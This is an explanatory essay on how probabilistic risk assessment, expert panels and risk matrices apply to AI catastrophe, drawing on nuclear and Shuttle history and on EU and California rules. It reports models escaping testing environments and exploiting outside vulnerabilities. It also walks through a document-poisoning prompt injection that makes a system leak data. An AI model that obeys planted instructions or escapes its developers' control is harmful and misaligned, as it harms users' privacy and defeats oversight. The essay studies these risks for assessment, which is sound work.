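# Standard risk analysis methods applied to AI catastrophe: what they add and what they distort

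## Risk, uncertainty and the tools in question

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong in an activity, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Engineers developed its main methods for nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and insurers and governments use many of the same methods for disasters too rare to learn about from experience. Over the past few years, AI developers, academic researchers and regulators have applied these methods to catastrophes that advanced AI might cause or help people cause. The usual examples are a small group building a biological weapon with a model's guidance, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a system escaping its developer's control.

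There is no statistical record of AI catastrophes. A formal method can still be useful, because it makes analysts write down their assumptions so others can criticize them. But it can also make a guess look like a measurement. Which of these happens depends a good deal on the kind of ignorance the analyst faces, and risk analysts have separate terms for several kinds.

### Three questions about risk

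The definition that engineering textbooks still teach comes from two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a table. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

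R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They also held that risk depends on the observer. A man in Los Angeles who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said it was safe to reach inside.

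TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, gives a shorter formula, probability times consequence, as an "often-used definition". Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose three possible accidents have yearly probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and would kill 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 people respectively. Each contributes one expected death a year, so on this measure preventing the smallest accident is worth exactly as much as preventing the largest. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives, for every level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. Here it falls from about 10% for ten deaths or more, to about 0.1% for a thousand or more, to one in a million for a million. Because analysts are usually unsure of the probabilities behind such a curve, Kaplan and Garrick wanted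 a family of curves to show that uncertainty as well.

Any list of risk scenarios is finite, and critics of the first big reactor study had already objected that the accident to worry about is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a category called "other" to the table, with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is some evidence for a machine that has run for decades, but it is much weaker for AI models. They are only a few years old and keep changing, so a lack of accidents with last year's model is little evidence about next year's.

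Standards differ on whether risk means only harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Work on AI catastrophe generally uses the second definition.

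### Kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. An unfamiliar die involves both. No amount of study will reveal whether the next throw will be a six, but a few thousand throws would show whether the die is loaded. Kaplan and Garrick made a closely related distinction between "frequency", the result of repeated trials, and "probability", a number that expresses someone's state of knowledge. Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is epistemic, but researchers cannot reduce it in the standard way, by running repeated trials.

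Decision theorists classify problems differently, by how much the evidence establishes about the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They often use "risk" more narrowly than engineers do, only for cases where both are known. The standard example is a roll of a fair die, which has six possible outcomes, each with a probability of one in six.

Ambiguity arises when the possible outcomes are known but the evidence does not fix their probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic illustration in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on black for the same prize, most people choose red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", again for the same prize, most people choose "black or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls would win.

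No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If people bet on whatever they think is more likely, the first choice means that P(red) > P(black). The second means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). People seem to be avoiding the unknown proportion itself.

This matters for risk analysis because Kaplan and Garrick took the opposite view as an axiom, that anyone can compare any two uncertain statements and say which is more likely, or that they are equally likely. To put numbers on the comparison, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence you feel that a blind draw will give 632 or less, and you can use the same scale for a horse race or a reactor accident. On this view, people who object that the data are too thin for probability have misunderstood what it is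 for, because with thin data there is "nothing else one can do but use probability".

Someone who thinks this way can call Ellsberg's bettors mistaken. Nothing favours black over yellow, so black gets a probability of one third, the same as red, and a sensible person is indifferent between the bets. That answer is consistent, but it gives the same probability to red, whose thirty balls somebody counted, as to black, whose share somebody assumed. A regulator who has to act on a probability may well want to know whether it was counted or assumed. Some theorists keep the two apart by representing a belief as a range of probabilities, which requires new decision rules. The coupon basket ensures that two experts who both say "5%" mean the same thing, but it doesn't ensure that 5% is right.

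Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The clearest example is a technology that nobody has built yet, because analysts cannot list its possible effects, let alone say how likely each one is. Much of the debate about AI catastrophe involves deep uncertainty or something close to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, observes that people in this field dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the values of the main parameters. But a laboratory can still measure some parts of the problem, such as how often a given model completes a given hacking task, by running the task many times. A sensible analysis will not treat that number and the chance of human extinction as the same kind of quantity.

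### Four tools

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks a possible accident into sequences of events. A fault tree works back from the accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and an event tree works forward from a trigger through the success or failure of each safeguard. The analyst assigns a probability to every basic event, then calculates the probability of the accident and which failures matter most. Jackson and colleagues stress that the method assumes people can identify in advance how a system might fail, which is reasonable for a cooling system but doubtful for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for their own purposes.

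A Delphi study collects judgments from a panel of experts, usually anonymous, over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study produces group estimates and some indication of how far the panel still disagrees. These results are a more orderly record of what the panel believes and include no new observations of the world.

An expected-value calculation multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the products. The result is a single number, which an analyst can conveniently compare with the cost of a precaution. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted this calculation as a description of risk because it produces only one number.

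A risk matrix sorts each hazard into a category of likelihood and a category of severity. The cell where the two categories meet gives the hazard's overall rating, often as a colour. This method needs no exact figures, but hazards of very different size can land in the same cell.

### Three features of the AI problem

Three features of AI catastrophe strain all of these tools, and they serve as tests for each method.

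There are few or no past events to count. Reactor analysts could at least look up how often pumps and valves fail, but for AI the nearest equivalent is a growing number of near misses. The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. These incidents provide evidence about the first branches of an event tree, but much less about the later ones, which lead from an escaped model to mass casualties and largely determine the final figure.

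Unlike natural hazards, attackers study defences for weak points, so a safeguard that would have stopped 90% of last year's attacks may stop far fewer once attackers know about it. Existing tools for cyber risk already account for hostile humans, but Jackson and colleagues note that these tools were designed for human threats with fairly stable characteristics. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer (Ziosi 2026), recorded that AI models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. This is evidence of capability, but it does not show an attacker adapting to a defence. Still, an attacker who has such a model and finds one flaw patched can search for another, and a fixed probability of a successful attack does not account for this.

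Capabilities also change while the assessment is under way. An expert panel or a fault tree can take months, and the model being assessed may be obsolete by the end. The Carnegie report covers the year after California passed its law on advanced AI in September 2025. It describes striking advances in AI in fields from mathematics to coding, and says that risks that had been hypothetical became documented during that year. An estimate from the start of the year may have been right when it was made but out of date by the end, and few methods specify how long their results remain valid.

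### What the law now requires

The choice between these methods no longer concerns only specialists. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, including the most advanced ones, on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

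Developers can meet these obligations by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its part on catastrophe, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to examine four "systemic risks" in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must model how the harm could occur and then estimate its probability and severity, using "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both steps.

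The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as whatever the providers of such models accept as working best at the time. Neither definition names a method, so Jackson and colleagues are right in substance to complain that the Code leaves "state of the art" undefined. Specialists have no consensus on it either, so a company has wide room to choose its method.

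Companies have just as much freedom in how they state the result. The Code accepts a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate format, and the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Its examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, reserves the term "risk analysis" for methods with numerical results and calls the rest qualitative assessment, so she would count only the last of these examples as risk analysis.

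Nor does a signatory have to base any decision on the estimate alone. It may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it defines acceptable risk mainly by tiers of model capability, to which it "may" add risk estimates. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment and for people getting round the safeguards, so the drafters plainly had two of the three difficulties in mind. They left the company to decide how large a margin is enough. A recital on the precautionary principle mentions the shortage of data but gives no figure either.

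California went about it differently. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, puts numbers on severity. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

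- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Kaplan and Garrick ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. This definition addresses the first question with a short list and the third with two figures. Its only wording on likelihood is "foreseeable and material", which leaves unclear whether a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster would both qualify or only one would. The definition also excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total.

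Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing such risks and summarise the results whenever they release a new frontier model. They can choose their own methods, since the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. But the act may ease the shortage of data. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year.

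New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The California governor's November recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. If the legislature agrees, state officials will have to decide what counts as an adequate risk estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Drafters in both Brussels and California have so far left that decision to developers.

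## Reactors and the Space Shuttle: how probabilistic risk assessment performed

Engineers have applied probabilistic risk assessment to reactors and spacecraft for about fifty years, long enough to compare some of their predictions with what happened. The arithmetic is simple, but a lot of the trouble comes from its assumption that components, such as two valves, fail independently of each other.

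### Two valves and a shared cause

Suppose a reactor has two backup valves, either of which can let in enough cooling water, and each fails to open once in every 1,000 demands. The fault tree for "no backup cooling" joins the two failures with an AND gate, because both must happen. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 and gets one in a million. (If the reactor needed both valves, the gate would be an OR, and the answer would be about one in 500.)

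Now suppose that a tenth of each valve's failures come from something that disables both at once, such as a fire in a cable tray or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The probability of losing both valves becomes:

(0.1 × 1/1,000) + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, which engineers call common-cause failures, and it is over a hundred times as large as the second. A third identical valve would cut the independent estimate to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the real figure stays at about one in 10,000. The "tenth" is the hardest number to find. Maintenance logs contain many single valve failures but very few double ones, so the analyst often has to guess.

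### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in 1975. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

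Rasmussen's team drew event trees for initial failures such as a burst pipe. They used fault trees to estimate the probability that each safety system would fail, from data on pumps, pipes, valves, and operator and maintenance errors. This let them estimate how often a whole system would fail even if nobody had ever seen it happen. They couldn't rely on the operating record alone, because US commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. That record could only rule out a core melt rate much above one in 70 per reactor-year, while the trees gave an estimate of one in 20,000.

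The team thought that the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody in the short term. For 100 reactors, they put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year. They noted in the executive summary that a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in a US population centre. They gave the uncertainty in their probabilities as a factor of five either way.

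Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the fault-tree and event-tree method sound but found the study's error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had treated common-cause failure inadequately, which probably made the figure too low. But the team had also used regulators' cautious assumptions throughout and given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which tended to make it too high. When Robert MacNeil asked Lewis in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* whether the findings might be right without there being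 any way to measure whether they were, Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

Lewis and colleagues were harshest about a calculation for control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. A single rod fails with a probability of about one in 10,000, so if the rods are independent the answer is 10⁻¹². If, on the other hand, one rod failure in a hundred takes the others with it, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean:

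√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 500 times higher than the average the team used, and the team had no good reason to choose one over the other. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." Commission staff later made a better estimate for the whole shutdown system, using a test that showed a German reactor's shutdown system did not work. Their figure was four to five times higher than Rasmussen's.

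An accident had already shown how much shared causes matter. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that engineers had regarded as independent. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team estimated a 63% chance that those four would have failed sooner, when the reactor was in greater danger. They treated the failures as random in time, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours. But the valves had failed because they used up the compressed air in a tank they shared. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

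The reviewers disagreed about how much accidents that nobody had thought of would add to the total risk. Some believed they would add little, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

### Three core-melt accidents

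Six months after the review, in March 1979, a stuck valve let coolant escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett mainly blame poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which Rasmussen's team left out when estimating the chance of losing emergency cooling (*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, 2014). At Chernobyl in 1986, operators took actions that existing risk analyses did not cover. That reactor was also a Soviet design, unlike any that Rasmussen's team had studied.

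The 2011 Fukushima accident was a common-cause failure. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Extra generators protect well against one of them failing to start, but they help little if the same wave reaches them all. Lewis and colleagues had already put floods and tsunamis on a short list of common causes in 1978.

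The predicted rate was one in 20,000, but the observed rate depends on how you count. Benjamin and colleagues give three observed rates, and counting each melted reactor at Fukushima separately gives a fourth.

| Core melts in the count | Rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the 1975 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
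| Fukushima alone, as the only accident from a known type of risk | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Five melted reactors, in about 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |

The third count excludes two accidents because the analysts had missed their causes, so it is a poor defence of the overall forecast. It suggests that the analysts were about right on the risks they knew of, but one accident is very thin evidence. People who live near a reactor care about the total risk, which Benjamin and colleagues conclude was four to ten times the predicted level when the study came out.

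Chance could account for some of the gap. If one in 20,000 had been the true rate for all the world's reactors, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 accidents on average, and three or more about 4% of the time. That is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that the estimate was too low. The observed rate of one in 5,000 is within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed, so the estimate was more accurate than its reputation suggests, although the early rate of one in 2,000 is well outside that range.

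Nuclear industry analysts had disputed Lewis's verdict. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report on reviews for the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study understated risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and most likely overstated it. The later worldwide record shows an understatement right at that limit. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, supported Lewis on the width of the error bounds. They recalculated the uncertainty for early deaths, widening the study's factor of four on consequences to 15 and its factor of five on probabilities to 20.

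All this concerns core melts, the more frequent kind of event in the study. Nobody will be able to check the one-in-a-million figure for 1,000 early deaths against experience for a very long time.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

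The managers arrived at their number without using a fault tree. A NASA document argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". It also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman preferred to estimate risk from failure counts. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 reasonable for mature rockets, and slightly better than 1 in 100 possible with special care. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it fair to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500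 seconds per mission, that is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding any of the known problems that engineers had yet to solve. Other estimates for the same engines ranged from 1 or 2 in 100, from an independent engineer, to 1 in 100,000, again from management.

NASA eventually built a full PRA of the Shuttle, and near the end of the programme its analysts used it to estimate the risk at each earlier stage. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. It then fell nearly tenfold in steps, mostly after the two fatal accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The news site collectSPACE reported the odds of disaster as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues, drawing on the same line of work, give 1 in 12 for the first flight.

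These are also model results, from analysts who already knew about both accidents. If the odds were 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, the chance that all 24 flights before Challenger came back safely was about 7%. So NASA was rather lucky, or the estimate is somewhat high. Either way, the engineers' 1 in 100 was too optimistic, and the managers' figure was wrong by a factor of thousands.

To estimate how well a good PRA would have done at the time, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the retrospective model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown. That is a large error, but far smaller than the managers'. Less thorough formal estimates for the Shuttle had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, so a formal analysis did not guarantee even that much accuracy.

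### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some calculations produce far smaller probabilities than these. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up, members of the public worried that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

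Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider as a test case for a general objection to such numbers. A scientist who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability on condition that the argument behind it is sound. But the theory may be wrong, or the model, or somebody may have slipped in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

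P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk, which is a thousand times the model's figure. More precision in the model doesn't help, because the total would still be about one in a million even if the model's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

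For less extreme risks the same correction hardly matters. Added to a core-melt probability of one in 20,000, which is 50 in a million, an extra one in a million is only 2%. (The chance of a serious flaw in a study as large as Rasmussen's was, of course, much greater than 1 in 1,000.)

The formula's weakness is P(X|not A), which is an invented number in the example, so anyone can raise or lower the total by choosing another. A mistake in a proof that the collider is safe only returns us to whatever we believed before reading the proof, and people differ about that. The formula therefore cannot correct a bad estimate. I think its proper use is to test extreme claims. To accept 10⁻⁴⁰ as the actual risk, you must also believe that the whole second term is no larger than about 10⁻⁴⁰, and no one has reasoned reliably enough in the past to support that belief.

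A second argument for safety that rests on different assumptions helps a good deal, because the case fails only if both arguments are flawed. But two arguments, like two valves, can fail from a shared cause. If the same people wrote both, or both depend on the same theory, multiplying their chances of error repeats the fault tree's mistake of treating the failures as independent.

### Finding the weak points

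Defenders of PRA often reply that the headline number was never its main use. Lewis and colleagues roughly agreed, advising the Commission not to use PRA for absolute probabilities without adequate data, and to use it much more for deciding which problems to fix first. Their example was a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. Rasmussen's team had identified it as the largest contributor to the core-melt probability in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had already dealt with it by the time of the review.

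Three Mile Island is even better evidence. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small coolant leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, at a time when much of the attention was on large pipe breaks. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident six months later involved a small leak and human error. The team had overlooked the control-room instruments, but a regulator who acted on its ranking would have focused on the kinds of failure that occurred.

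*Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* reports that NASA managers came to use the Shuttle PRA in reviews before each flight and in decisions during missions. Its examples include the decision to fly to the Hubble Space Telescope. Hamlin recommends the method to new programmes mainly for finding what drives the risk.

This defence is limited because a ranking depends on the same trees as the total. An accident that nobody put in the tree gets no rank, and a bad guess about a shared cause can put the wrong item at the top. The Shuttle's biggest dangers became obvious only after its two accidents. Regulators therefore seldom rely on PRA alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines PRA probabilities with engineering judgment, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that all five industries it surveyed, including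 nuclear power and aviation, also impose some fixed requirements that apply whatever the calculated probability.

### What made the method useful

Reactor analysts could list a reactor's parts and say what each was for, and they filled gaps in reactor failure data with figures from other industries. Where they had no data, they used judgment. Lewis and colleagues defended this because the analysts had asked experienced engineers about single steps, never about the overall probability of a core melt. The reviewers worried about judgments on events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's main pressure vessel bursting. Researchers who adapt PRA to AI have to rely on judgment for much more of the calculation.

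The assessments also depended on stable designs. Rasmussen's team warned readers not to multiply their figure by the number of reactors expected in 2000, since later reactors would be different. Even for 1975, they had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Some of those lacked a safety feature that cut one accident's calculated probability tenfold. Keeping a design also helped with rockets. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets were about ten times as likely to fail as their known risks implied. The American Delta, which engineers built from an older rocket by replacing its unreliable parts, was about as likely to fail as its known risks implied. A small change can undo some of this benefit. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris struck the vehicle, and the estimated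 risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

Warnings also tend to precede accidents in these machines. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring on any run. After 10,000 runs, there is only about a 1% chance that the accident has happened, but engineers will have seen the first failure about 100 times and the first two together about once. These warnings help only if people interpret them correctly. Before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights. NASA officials noted that the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all.

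Finally, these calculations excluded deliberate attempts to cause an accident. Rasmussen's team left out sabotage, and Lewis and colleagues, who objected to much else in the study, called that omission proper because no one could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

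## Scoring AI hazards in bands of likelihood and severity

Engineers can break a reactor into parts with known failure rates, but they can't do this for a neural network. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the nuclear engineers' practice of tracing accidents step by step, but uses a list of an AI system's features instead of a list of parts, and broad bands instead of precise probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a US nonprofit, have put the method into a spreadsheet workbook called PRA for AI.

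The method covers a wide range of harms, but in less depth than a study of a single danger would. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The final score comes from a risk matrix, which has well-known faults.

### From a system's features to a harm

Assessors start with a taxonomy of "aspects" in four categories. Capabilities are things the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers dangerous subjects, such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the access and resources that let the system act, such as software tools. Impact domains are the things harmed, from people's bodies to ecosystems. The categories divide into ten groups and about 60 aspects. The taxonomy lists clusters of hazards and individual hazards under the aspects, and assessors add their own.

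The assessor imagines each aspect at the highest level it could plausibly reach in this system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. This includes harm from things the system does well, such as inventing a scam that works, and from things it does badly, such as misjudging the state of a power plant. More thorough assessments also consider pairs of aspects, since knowledge of computer security is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

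This search should find hazards that a short list of well-known dangers would miss. It still depends on the assessor's imagination, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the workbook's ready-made examples may narrow the range of hazards assessors consider.

Next, the assessor traces a pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system answers questions from a store of documents and can add new documents to the store by itself. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the store. Later, while answering a routine question, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends sensitive data to an outsider. The pathway starts from a capability, "autonomous data management", and ends in the impact domain of individual privacy and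 security.

### The bands and the grid

The workbook has nine likelihood levels and six severity levels. Likelihood is the probability of the outcome within a period the assessors choose, such as one year or five. Each combination of likelihood and severity has a risk level from 0 to 9. In the grid below, each row and column shows the lower limit of its band, except the last row, which shows an upper limit.

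| Probability | 1+ deaths | 20+ deaths | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
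| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The severity bands are much wider than the likelihood bands. Wisakanto and colleagues set the death thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on up to about 503 million. They made each band wider than the last because harm from AI can cascade through society. Other kinds of damage have their own thresholds. Those in dollars are mostly set at about $10 million per death, so $35 trillion of damage counts the same as 3.5 million deaths. Two entries look like misprints. The dollar threshold matching 40,000 deaths is $40 billion instead of $400 billion, and the threshold for lost jobs drops from 12 million in the fourth band to 15,000 in the fifth.

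The likelihood scale has no band for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so a hazard that would kill everyone rates 6 at the upper edge of that gap and 0 at the lower edge.

The workbook includes familiar examples at each level to help assessors judge small odds, but at least four are in the wrong band. Seven heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 128 but is listed between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Rolling a double six three times in a row has odds of about 1 in 47,000 but is listed between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Two poker hands, the straight flush and four of a kind, are swapped. These errors are easy to fix, and the workbook is still an early version. But they involve coins, dice and cards, whose odds anyone can calculate exactly, unlike the odds of an AI catastrophe.

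### Scoring the poisoned document

An assessor scores a scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. The paper gives a simplified version:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues give no scores for the poisoned document, so the numbers here are invented. The system accepts outside documents, so the first factor is 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody tries the attack within a year, a 30% chance that the document gets past the system's filter, and a 5% chance that the resulting leak does between $10 million and $200 million of damage. The product is 0.0075, or about 1 in 133, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The damage falls in the lowest severity band, along with one of the paper's examples, a new scam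 that nets about $20 million. The grid gives this combination a risk level of 3.

A laboratory could directly measure only one of these numbers, the 30%. Wisakanto and colleagues use a similar result, a 30% success rate against a safety filter, to show how test evidence can support a single step. But an attacker who fails can rewrite the document and try again. If ten attempts each have an independent 30% chance, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. This raises the scenario's probability to about 1 in 41 and its risk level to 4. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for the number of opportunities, but assessors have to guess how persistent and inventive the attackers will be.

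When a team does the assessment, its members first score each scenario separately. If their scores differ a lot, they compare reasons and may revise, much as in a Delphi study. The team then keeps the highest remaining score. The workbook produces a report card with the highest risk level in each aspect group and the highest overall. If another scenario in the same group as the poisoned document scores 5, the card shows only the 5. The document's 3 is still recorded in a log of every scenario and its reasoning, and the scenario is counted in a separate table of how many scenarios fall in each cell of the grid.

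### Why the bands are so wide

An insurer can work out the probability of a house fire from past claims. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for events that have never happened, a precise probability would give a false impression of accuracy, and assessors can choose a band more easily. They add that a broad band spares assessors the laborious work of estimating the uncertainty around every figure.

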